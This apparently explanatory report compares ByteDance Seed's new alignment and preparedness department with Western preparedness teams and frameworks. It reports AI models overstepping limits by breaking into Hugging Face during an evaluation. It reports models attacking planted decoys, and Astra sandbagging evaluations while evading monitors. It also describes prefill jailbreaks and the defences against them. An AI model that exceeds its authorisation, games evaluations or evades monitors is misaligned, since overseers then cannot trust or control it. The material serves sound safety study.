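# ByteDance Seed's Alignment and Preparedness Department Compared with Preparedness Teams at Western AI Labs

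## What a preparedness team does

Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up an alignment and preparedness department in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The term "preparedness" comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which used it to name a safety team in 2023.

### Alignment and preparedness

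Alignment is the work of making a model act as humans intend and within set limits. Caijing's report on Seed's department, *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), uses nearly the same definition. Alignment matters most for agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a code environment to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, because an agent can take actions nobody asked for.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The evaluation was a hacking exercise, so the models were supposed to build attacks, but not to break into another company's computers. OpenAI later based a test on the episode, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its staff planted decoys around the hardest tasks from the same exercise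 to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. With the usual safeguards off, an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did.

A preparedness team looks for severe dangers in an AI company's models and decides what protections they need. The standard example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model could do this while following instructions, because a user who intends harm can ask for help with a laboratory procedure. Better instruction-following therefore doesn't reduce this danger unless someone has foreseen the request and set a limit that covers it. Biological weapons belong to a group of dangers known as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

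In his December 2023 talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, placed it on a spectrum with the company's other safety teams (Madry, 2023). At one end, Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products. At the other, Superalignment worried about bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness took what was left, "bad people doing bad things with AI", though this wording makes its job hard to distinguish from that of Safety Systems. Madry emphasized change over time. His staff were to measure how dangerous AI is now, forecast how that will shift, and have protection ready before it does.

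The distinction between preparedness and alignment has since become less clear. A model that can break into well-defended computers can do the same damage whether a criminal directs it or it strays from its task. OpenAI had to guard against both under one set of rules before releasing Astra. Seed's decision to put alignment and preparedness in one department is therefore less odd than it would look on Madry's spectrum.

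### Where the term came from

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Starting a New Team to Reduce Risk From Future AI* (2023) reported that day. For the UK's upcoming AI Safety Summit, OpenAI presented the misuse of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) as a separate concern from aligning superintelligence, and one that needed its own team.

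In the announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI asked three questions. How dangerous are frontier models when people misuse them, now and in the future? How can a company monitor, evaluate, predict and protect against their dangerous capabilities? And what could thieves do with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work? The team was to cover four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

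OpenAI also ran a public contest to find dangers it might have missed, offering $25,000 in credits to each of ten winners. It received hundreds of entries, and the winning ideas included crashing planes through radio frequencies and tampering with patients' doses of medicine. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, but OpenAI took persuasion off its list in April 2025, saying it did not fit its definition of severe harm.

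Madry said in his talk that a company needs more than a team, because "just wanting to do something might not be enough when we talk about safety." It also needs procedures that make the right things happen repeatedly and reliably. Nine days later, on 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published those procedures as the first Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta". Under the framework, OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without protections. With protections in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI acknowledged that the levels were "speculative".

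The name came from OpenAI, but others had already proposed binding rules for dangerous capabilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, according to METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### The cycle of work

Preparedness staff describe a threat, set a capability threshold, test the model, choose safeguards, judge whether these suffice, seek a decision on release, and watch for incidents that require them to start again. Much of this process is widely accepted. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for the UK government, recommends threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. OpenAI set out the whole process in its *Preparedness Framework*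 (2025), the second version of its rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework by August 2026.

A preparedness team describes a threat by writing down who could cause a catastrophe, what skills and steps it would take, and where a model would help. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions.

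- There is a plausible causal path from the model to the harm.
- Testers can measure the ability in question.
- The harm is severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

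The biological weapon scenario passes. In it, a terrorist with a little scientific training wants to make an agent that specialists already know how to make.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's rules require stronger protection. For example, OpenAI's 2023 scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats had four levels. A model was rated "low" if it was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, "medium" if it helped people who were already experts, "high" if it gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and "critical" if it helped anyone at all. A model that could help an expert invent a new weapon was also rated high or critical, depending on how deadly the weapon was. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels and defined "high" as giving novices more help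 than the tools of 2021 could.

Other companies set different thresholds, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. In the texts that METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The threshold at Magic, a smaller American developer, was a model that could enable a non-expert to synthesise "a viable pandemic agent".

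The team then tests the model. OpenAI's testers ask it about five stages of making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. They use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, to learn what a determined attacker could get from it. They run automated tests first, and may follow them with questioning by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out.

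A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, based on tests in which staff pushed it to evade its monitors. For such reasons, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgement. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it could not "rule out" a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

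A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm. OpenAI's options against malicious users include training the model to refuse, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, monitoring requests, banning accounts and checking identities. Its options against a model that behaves in ways its developers did not intend include restricting the model's access to the internet and passwords, having a second AI monitor its actions, and requiring human approval. Protecting the model's weights matters in both cases, because anyone who steals them can run the model without monitoring.

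The hardest judgement in the cycle is whether the safeguards are sufficient. Testers can attack the safeguards and count the failures. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%. These counts do not establish how many failures are tolerable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but sets no numerical threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it proposed to work towards safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use, and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the field as a whole lacks a stable scientific consensus, and its emerging safety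 practices often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it.

Besides approving or rejecting a release, a company can ask for more evidence, add protections, or give access to only some customers. OpenAI, for example, released Astra on 3 September 2026 but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Staff then monitor the models and use what they learn from incidents in the next round of work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its systems and built the decoy test. The models in that incident were still under evaluation, which is a good reason to start monitoring long before launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI set out separate controls for research, internal use and release to customers, and procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing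 them.

### Other names, and five questions

A safety framework is a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to the protections they require. METR counted twelve companies with documents of this general kind in December 2025, none of them from mainland China. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. The contents vary. Nine of the twelve companies had capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

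Since neither a team's name nor a document's title reveals much, a comparison of companies has to rest on five questions.

1. What dangers does the function cover? In METR's comparison Meta listed cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind also had harmful manipulation and misalignment. Even "CBRN" needs checking: since 2025 OpenAI has tracked biological and chemical dangers closely and kept nuclear and radiological ones on a secondary list for research.
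2. Who leads it, and to whom does that person report? The reporting line, the chain of managers above a team, shows whether its head answers to the person in charge of building the models or to somebody with less stake in the launch date.
3. What written rules apply? A company can hire safety researchers without ever stating which test result would oblige it to do anything. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to comply with it.
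4. Who can stop a release? The answer may be a chief executive, a board, a committee or nobody in particular.
5. What can outsiders verify? Third-party evaluation, meaning tests by an organisation other than the model's maker, is the main check on a company's account of itself. In 2023 OpenAI promised independent audits of its risk grades. Its 2025 text provides for outside evaluation of models that warrant deeper testing, "when available and feasible".

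### Mandate and power

A mandate is the job a company formally gives a team. The power to stop a release is the authority to delay or forbid a launch or further training. Even a team with a very wide mandate may lack this power.

Under OpenAI's December 2023 arrangement, for example, the Preparedness team ran the evaluations, updated the risk grades, looked for new dangers and sent a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. If a danger grew quickly, the team could ask for an urgent review. Its findings went to a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company. The group's chair sent each case, with a draft recommendation, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen, who made the decision. The board could reverse it. The decision-maker could also act without the advisers, who in OpenAI's words did not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's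 leadership appointed the advisers.

On paper, the rules also bound the executive, since OpenAI was not to release a model graded above "medium". But changes to the grades went through the same process, with the same executive making the final decision, so whoever wanted to launch a model also decided how dangerous it was rated. When Madry presented the plan, an audience member objected that an advisory group made up only of OpenAI staff had a clear selection bias. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said the company would also seek outside advice.

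A team without a veto can still be useful. Its report may persuade an executive to wait, and a written finding is awkward to ignore once the board has a copy. This influence is hard to see from outside the company. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August 2026 and published its reasons, but it did not name the person or body that made the decision.

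## ByteDance Seed's new department

### The email and the recruitment post

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported that Seed had announced a new department, "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness", in an internal email to staff. English summaries appeared the same day, including TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) and Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). On 14 October Seed published a recruitment post on WeChat that used the shorter name "Alignment & Preparedness". Both names appear to refer to the same department. The longer one probably just places it within the organisation that builds Seed's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind ByteDance's AI products.

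The recruitment post is a public statement by Seed, so outsiders can hold the company to it. The email was meant for staff, and the public knows of it only through journalists. Securities Times (证券时报) wrote in *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险* that its own reporter had learned of the email, but its account follows The Paper's almost word for word. It also attributed to ByteDance the claim that no other frontier lab in China had a separate department of this kind. ByteDance therefore seems to have helped reporters with the story. That makes the details more likely to be accurate, but it also means that five newspapers reporting the same details provide about as much evidence as one.

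### Leadership and staff

Yan Lin (严林) leads the department and, under the October arrangement, reported to Wu Yonghui, then the head of Seed. Press coverage doesn't mention Yan's earlier job or field of research. In August, a machine-translated news item on Webull, a brokerage's website, reported that Seed was appointing a separate, unnamed head for "AI security". Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, so this person may have overseen much the same work as Yan's department. The person may have been Yan, but nobody has confirmed it.

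Wu's career is better documented. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *梁汝波亲自下场，字节大换血* (2026) that Wu joined ByteDance from Google DeepMind in February 2025 to run foundation model research, and took charge of all of Seed that October. Wu, who was Yan's manager, was therefore also responsible for building the models that Yan's staff would test.

This arrangement may have lasted only eight weeks. On 8 December 2026 ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that he would head Seed himself. Wu is staying and reports to Liang, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) article *字節跳動CEO梁汝波親自執掌AI部門* (2026). Huxiu placed Wu at the same level as several other managers, including heads of Seed's departments who had reported to him since August. If Liang moved all the department heads up in this way, Yan now reports to him too. Huxiu did not name Yan among these managers, but its list was incomplete.

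The department now has a direct line to the chief executive, which would normally count as a promotion for a safety team, but it has lost a possible route of appeal. Until December, if Wu had overruled Yan about a release, Yan could in principle have appealed to Liang, who was outside Seed. Now the same person heads both Seed and the company. Liang's letter to staff, which Huxiu reprinted, doesn't mention safety or alignment, though a letter about the structure of the whole company need not cover every department.

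Seed staffed the department from two existing teams. It moved in the Responsible AI team, which did research on making agents and foundation models safer and also helped ByteDance's product teams with safety and ethics, according to a ByteDance job advertisement. The other staff came from the Chat team, and only some of its members moved. TechNode had reported on that team in August, when Seed reorganised its foundation-model work into four departments:

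- Pretrain Data, which prepares the material that models learn from.
- Horizon RL, which works on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score.
- Product Posttrain-Work, which adapts models for business use and for work as agents.
- Product Posttrain-Chat, which does the same for the dialogue models that consumers use.

The product staff came from Chat, which is a little surprising because the email stressed agents and the agent specialists were in Work. The reason may be that ByteDance's consumer assistant, Doubao, now carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Zheng Jiayi's *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026), an analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, suggested another motive. With researchers and product staff in one department, a failure found in testing could lead more quickly to a change in training, and then in the product. This is Zheng's inference, and Seed has not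 explained the choice.

Seed is also looking for ten researchers from anywhere in the world to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. Singapore is not on the list, though Seed has a laboratory or at least job openings there. On its careers page in November, Seed invited the researchers to join it in "advancing model capabilities and safety in tandem". This would appeal to a researcher, but it is an awkward brief for a preparedness team, which will sometimes have to recommend delaying advances in capabilities.

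### Rules of behaviour and safety tests

Seed divided the department's work into three areas in its recruitment post, which Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) summarised in *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026). The post begins with the basics: a set of rules for how models should behave and a scientific system for evaluating whether they are safe.

Rules of this kind, often called a model specification, have to cover not only forbidden subjects but also whose instructions take priority when a user and a company's system disagree, and which actions an agent must not take without asking. Evaluators then turn the rules into tests. For example, to test a rule that an agent may not delete a user's files without permission, an evaluator can set up a simulated computer full of files, tell the agent to free up some space, and check afterwards which files are missing. Grading only the agent's final message would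 be a mistake, because an agent can delete the wrong folder and still report that it has tidied up. AsiaOne reported that the department's planned research includes testing environments for agents.

Seed also wants models to get better at noticing risks and defending themselves. One common risk for an agent is text that someone has planted in a web page or email to give it new orders. The agent has to read this material to do its job, so it must learn to treat the planted text as information, not as an instruction from its user.

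Every company that sells access to a model needs some version of this. Seed has not released the text of its rules or the pass marks, which determine how strict its version is.

### Safety training at every stage

The department's job is to look for better safety and alignment training methods at four stages of model development. Developers have different tools at each stage.

- In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Developers can remove dangerous material from the collection beforehand. This has an advantage over later methods: a user may talk a model out of a refusal, but cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired.
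- Mid-training is a looser term for further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, for example of code or long documents. Developers can use it to add material that shows the behaviour they want.
- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked examples. These can include refusing a request, or stopping to ask for permission.
- In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and changes so as to score higher. If the scoring system rewards only finished tasks, a model that gets round a restriction in order to finish will earn a reward for doing so. Developers therefore have to build the restriction into the score.

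Seed's plan also includes automatic attack and defence between models. Usually, one model generates attacks meant to make another break its rules, and the second is trained to resist the ones that work. The attacker then has to find new attacks, and the process repeats. Computers can run far more rounds than human testers could. However, the defending model becomes good at resisting this particular attacker, which may miss attacks a determined person would try. The defender can also learn to refuse too much, because a model that refuses every request never breaks its rules. Testers therefore have to check that it still does ordinary work, and bring in human attackers from time to time. Seed has not described how it would run this process.

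Yan's department also faces an organisational difficulty because it doesn't own most of these stages. Under the August structure, Pretrain Data controls much of what goes into pretraining, and Horizon RL runs reinforcement learning. To change what a model learns, safety researchers would need those departments to accept a filter that might reduce performance somewhat, or a scoring rule that makes training slower. In October Yan and the other heads all reported to Wu, so Wu could have settled a disagreement. It is unclear how Seed settles one now, and nobody has reported that Yan can require other departments to accept such changes.

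### Risks that nobody has foreseen

The remaining area of work concerns unknown risks. Seed wants a model's training to generalise to cases its developers never thought of. It also wants to improve the model's "positive judgement" (正向判断能力). Seed doesn't define this phrase, but it seems to mean the ability to work out the right thing to do, rather than check a request against a list of prohibitions.

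Training will sometimes fail, so Seed adds three mechanisms for unknown risks: monitoring, blocking and attribution. For example, an agent assigned to repair a program might start probing other computers on the same network. Monitoring would let staff or a second model notice the probing, and blocking would cut off the agent's access before it got further. Attribution would establish why it happened. The agent may have followed instructions planted on a web page, learned the behaviour in reinforcement learning, or had passwords that nobody should have given it. Each cause needs a different repair, so without attribution a company may fix the wrong thing. AsiaOne listed tools for monitoring and explaining model behaviour among the department's research topics, and these would serve this purpose.

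Monitoring for the unknown is hard because it requires some idea of what to look for. During the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a monitor for hacking would have raised the alarm constantly and could still have missed that OpenAI's models had picked the wrong target.

This part of Seed's plan also differs from OpenAI's practice of setting thresholds for dangers named in advance. A company cannot set a threshold for a danger it has not thought of, so it can only build general defences and react fast. A company probably needs both approaches, but the general one gives outsiders much less to check. If a company promises stronger security once a model reaches a certain score, anyone who knows the score can see whether it kept the promise, but there is no similar test for a promise to be ready for surprises.

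### Agents, CBRN and the reason for the department

The press accounts of the email contain two specific concerns. One is the safety of agents, and the other is CBRN.

Agents get most of the attention, which ByteDance's products and Chinese regulation help explain. In June 2026 Seed released Seed2.1, a model it promoted as able to handle files, use tools, and write and run code in multi-step tasks. ByteDance put it into Doubao and its coding tool TRAE, and sells access to other companies through its cloud business. Doubao had 382 million active users that month, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Zheng, though many of them will never have used it as an agent. Zheng also pointed to Chinese government guidance from May 2026, under which users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions and an agent must not act beyond what its user has authorised. The department's stated goal,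 in similar language, is for models to complete tasks effectively within "safety and authorization constraints" (Yicai Global's translation). Zheng added that regulation alone doesn't explain the reorganisation.

Seed's email to its staff mentions CBRN once, and that line is most of the evidence that Seed means to guard against biological weapons. The two fullest accounts of the public recruitment post, from AsiaOne and Ifeng Tech, don't mention CBRN. Seed hasn't said which of the four CBRN dangers it considers most pressing, how it would test for any of them, or whether it has hired or consulted biologists. The Chinese wording presents CBRN as an example of "frontier capability risks", so the department may well cover others, such as large-scale hacking, but no report names them.

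In both the email and the post, Seed said it set up the department because, as models become more capable, safety and alignment no longer only protect against risk but also determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. Seed added in the post that the point of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) is to serve people, not just to be more intelligent.

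The commercial argument is sound but incomplete. Zheng observed that someone who is happy to let a model write a paragraph may not let it handle files or connect to a company's internal systems. Business customers want clear limits on what an agent may do, records of what it did, and a procedure for when something goes wrong. ByteDance will sell fewer agents if it cannot offer these, so it has a financial reason to do this work properly.

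The same reasoning is much weaker for CBRN. A customer whose files are deleted by an agent will notice and leave, but if a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be customers, and the model may have worked well for everyone who paid for it. A catastrophe would also ruin ByteDance, but it is unlikely in any given year, and the company could not see it coming from sales figures. Seed's stated reason therefore supports the department's alignment work better than its preparedness work, which requires rules that apply even when no customer asks for them.

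Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, took a more favourable view. He told Securities Times that Seed had raised safety from a subsidiary function to an independent core department, and that safety was becoming a requirement for putting the technology to use. Seed itself makes the second argument. The department is independent in that it is separate from Seed's other teams and has its own head, but it is still part of the organisation whose models it evaluates.

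### Resources and outside testing

According to AsiaOne's English account, Seed promised the department long-term investment, along with computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Ifeng Tech's summary uses a slightly vaguer Chinese phrase, resources that match (相匹配) frontier-model research, which could mean as much as the model builders get or just enough to keep up with them.

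This promise of dedicated computing is the most valuable one in the post, if Seed keeps it. Safety research on pretraining takes a lot of computing because researchers have to train models with and without a given change and compare them. Attack and defence between models does too, since both sides run continuously. A team without its own allocation has to ask for time on machines that the model builders also want, and it will tend to lose when a launch is close. But Seed has not said how much computing it will set aside, what share of its total that will be, or who decides when two teams want the same machines.

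Seed also said that it would seek independent testing and work with universities and research institutions. According to press reports, Seed spoke in the email of more open cooperation with outside evaluators, but it has not named any. It is unclear whether they would see a model before its release or could publish what they found. This matters because an evaluator who gets a week with a finished product and needs permission to publish is a much weaker check than one who tests early and reports freely.

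### What Seed has not published

Recruitment posts rarely contain detailed policies, and in October the department was only days old. The gaps would mean less if Seed had begun to fill them. But its careers page in November offered a recruitment notice and no policy, and the December announcements were about who manages whom. By early December 2026 the public record on the department still lacked the following:

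- **Capability thresholds.** Seed has not published any, for CBRN or anything else.
- **A safety framework.** The department is supposed to write rules for how models behave. Those are different from rules for how the company behaves when a model turns out to be dangerous, and Seed has not announced any plan to publish the latter.
- **Budget.** There is no figure for money or computing.
- **Total staff.** Ten is the number of researchers Seed wants to hire. The number who moved from the Responsible AI and Chat teams is not public, and neither is the division of work between them. The department could have twenty people or two hundred.
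- **Power to stop a release.** Nobody outside the company knows whether the department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or have a feature suspended. Zheng raised these questions on the day the news broke.

The last gap is the most important, because the department could do everything on Seed's list well and still have no power to delay a launch. Zheng argued that the public now needs mechanisms from Seed more than principles. Seed should say which models and products its evaluations cover, where outside tests come in the release process, and what happens to a launch when an evaluation goes badly.

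## Safety work at ByteDance and other Chinese developers before the department

The Responsible AI team that moved into Yan Lin's department in October reportedly dates from 2021. Two research papers give some idea of the expertise ByteDance already had, but neither lists Responsible AI as an affiliation. The 2023 paper came from ByteDance Research in San Jose, while ByteDance's contributors to the 2025 paper worked at Seed. One researcher, Xiaojun Xu, contributed to both. The papers are therefore better evidence of what ByteDance as a whole knew about safety than of what this team did.

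### Making a model forget

In 2023 the usual way to make a chatbot harmless was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. This requires examples of good answers, which are expensive because people often have to write them. Users report bad answers and testers can provoke them, so those are cheap to collect. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) investigated how well a developer could make a model harmless using only bad answers.

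Their method runs training backwards. Normally a developer shows a model some text and adjusts the weights to make that text more likely. Yao and colleagues took harmful answers to harmful questions and adjusted the weights to make those answers less likely. This technique, gradient ascent, can ruin a model if a developer uses it alone. After about 1,000 batches of examples, a small model had stopped giving harmful answers, but it also responded to a question about European languages by repeating the word "Answer". The researchers therefore combined three adjustments at each step:

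new weights = old weights − ε₁∇L(forget) − ε₂∇L(random) − ε₃∇L(normal)

Each L is a quantity that training is meant to reduce, ∇ gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and each ε sets the weight of its term.

- L(forget) is the model's usual prediction error on the harmful answers with the sign reversed, so reducing it makes the model worse at producing them.
- L(random) is the error on irrelevant, harmless answers to the same questions. Reducing it teaches the model to change the subject.
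- L(normal) measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions have drifted from those of the original model.

Yao and colleagues tested this on three small open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. An automated judge rated 47–54% of the models' answers to harmful questions as harmful before unlearning and 1–6% afterwards. The rate after unlearning was 1–7% on similar questions that the researchers had held back, so the models had not just memorised which questions to avoid. Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF.

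However, most of the new answers were blank or nonsensical. Yao and colleagues accepted this because they had given the models no examples of a good answer, but it weakens their claim to have beaten RLHF. On the smallest model, plain gradient ascent reduced harmful answers to 1%, compared with 4% for RLHF, mostly by making the model print white space. When they added the random answers, the text became about as varied as RLHF's, but the harmful rate was 6%. The best variant, and probably the one developers would want, trained the model to say "I can't assist it" and had a harmful rate of 1%.

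The paper covers everyday problems of a company that runs social networks. Its example questions are about insults, body weight and where to hide a corpse. In separate experiments, the researchers made models forget passages of *Harry Potter* and stop giving certain false answers. They also suggested using unlearning when users withdraw consent for their data or when local content policies change, and cited TikTok's community guidelines as one such policy.

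A developer could try the same technique on instructions for making a pathogen, but would need stronger evidence that it had worked. Yao and colleagues measured the models' answers, but a model that answers with white space may still contain the information, and someone with access to its weights might be able to retrain it to output that information.

### Stopping a harmful answer halfway

By 2025 many chat models reliably refused plainly harmful requests, but only at the start of an answer. An attacker could write the opening of the answer, known as a prefill, and the model would continue from there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prefill of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced refusals from almost 100% to below 10% in several models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer prefills, but it refused less than 25% of the time after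 one of 100 tokens.

Their solution, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the marker that chat software inserts before each of the model's turns. During safety training, the model learns to refuse right after that marker. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often switched to refusing.

They built two defences on this. In the simpler one, the software copies the conversation at regular intervals, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model continue from there for up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses in the copy, the software stops the real answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. In the stronger defence, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker and decides whether the answer is harmful. They trained it on 30,000 conversations, a third of them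 harmful.

To test the defences, they needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models to misbehave. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and they used the openings of these answers as prefills. The results below are for Gemma 2, a small Google model, after 500 harmful tokens. Each range covers four collections of harmful requests.

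| Defence | Refusals or blocks |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Earlier method: training the model to refuse mid-answer | 47–61.3% |
| Marker, with a copy of the conversation | 79.2–93.6% |
| Separate guard model from Meta | 91–94.9% |
| Separate guard model from IBM | 95.6–99.6% |
| Marker, with a classifier | 99.7–100% |

IBM's guard model came close, so the classifier's main advantage is that it is faster and uses less memory. At the end of a 10,000-token answer, a guard model's check took nearly half a second and used 938 MB of memory, while the classifier's took about 25 milliseconds and used 2–3 MB. These savings would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. On Gemma 2, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of answers in any of eight harmless test sets.

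The classifier also kept working after further training of the model, which matters to a company that adapts one model for several products. For a model trained to refuse mid-answer, 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate 100 tokens into an answer from 90% to 10%. With the classifier, the rate stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the method only makes sense where the operator controls the servers, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove the check. ByteDance could use the method in Doubao, which it runs itself. The researchers tested models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, but none from ByteDance, so it is unclear how well the method would work on Seed's models.

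They also suggested running the check just before an agent acts. That would suit the new department, which prioritizes agents. I expect it to be harder than checking chat text, though, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the user has allowed it.

Both papers are about safeguards. Neither measures whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, which is the part of preparedness that determines how strong the safeguards need to be.

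### Published tests of Seed's models

A developer usually publishes its own test results in a model card, a document describing a model and its capabilities. In the introduction to its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), ByteDance Seed promised tests of language, vision, work as an agent, and efficiency. The evaluation framework in its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) has four dimensions: scientific discovery, coding, learning from context, and real-world tasks. ByteDance had a model card online by the time it published *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), which cites rankings from 16 February.

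Neither list mentions safety, let alone CBRN, cyberattack or loss of control. The cards may still contain safety tests that their introductions leave out, but the omission suggests that ByteDance wrote them mainly to show customers and other researchers how capable the models are. The company openly acknowledged weaknesses in capability, saying that Seed2.0 was considerably behind Anthropic's Claude at coding and behind Google's Gemini on obscure knowledge.

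Some of the capability results are relevant to preparedness anyway. Seed1.8 scored 83.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.7%. On BioBench, a biology test, Seed1.8 scored 42.3% and GPT-5 48%. Seed's model was therefore close to a leading American model of the previous year on tests of scientific knowledge. A preparedness team could reasonably see that as a reason to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

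The scores cannot replace such a test. A model that answers exam questions well may or may not be able to help a novice rescue a failed laboratory procedure. Similarly, a model that repairs software may also be good at attacking it, but coding scores don't measure how good. The benchmarks are even less informative about loss of control, because most tests of agents reward finishing the task, and an agent that exceeded its permissions along the way could get full marks.

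The emphasis was the same when ByteDance launched Seed2.1 in June 2026. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reported that the company advertised the top score on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work.

### The reorganisations of August 2026

Two months before Seed announced its safety department, reporters learned of another ByteDance unit with a similar name. TechNode called it a department for AI data and "safety". Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, the English version of a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, called it data and "security". Both words are translations of 安全.

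The unit now has around 1,000 staff, many more than Yan's department is likely to have. It also ranks higher, on the same level as Seed itself, Flow (which makes ByteDance's AI products) and Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok). Its head, Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei), used to run platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. ByteDance began assembling the unit in early June from data teams across the company, including one of about 100 people formed in 2023.

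The unit's reported duties are almost entirely about data, despite its name. It sets standards for the training data used in all of ByteDance's foundation models, and it buys, generates and cleans that data and checks its quality. Cheng mentioned security and compliance staff in the 2023 team, so "security" may refer to obtaining data lawfully and protecting it. Neither account includes testing models for dangerous abilities among the unit's duties. ByteDance did not respond to 36Kr's questions, and it was still settling the unit's structure.

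Seed's own reorganisation took place in mid-August, judging by the Webull item from 21 August. It mostly merged scattered teams. Researchers who prepared training data for text, code, images and speech joined Pretrain Data, and several groups that refined models after pretraining joined Horizon RL. None of the four new departments had safety in its name.

The units' responsibilities differ more clearly than their names. Wang's unit supplies the data, Seed's four departments use it to build models and adapt them for products, and Yan's department is supposed to make the models safe. Their work overlaps most at the data stage. For example, if Yan's researchers wanted to filter out detailed virology protocols, they might need both Wang's unit and Pretrain Data to agree.

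More than 1,000 people at ByteDance worked on evaluating data for Seedance, its video model, according to Cheng, while Yan's department was advertising for ten researchers. Evaluating video data requires many people and safety research may not, but the Seedance figure gives a sense of how many people ByteDance will assign to a problem it considers central to a product.

### Was Seed the first in China?

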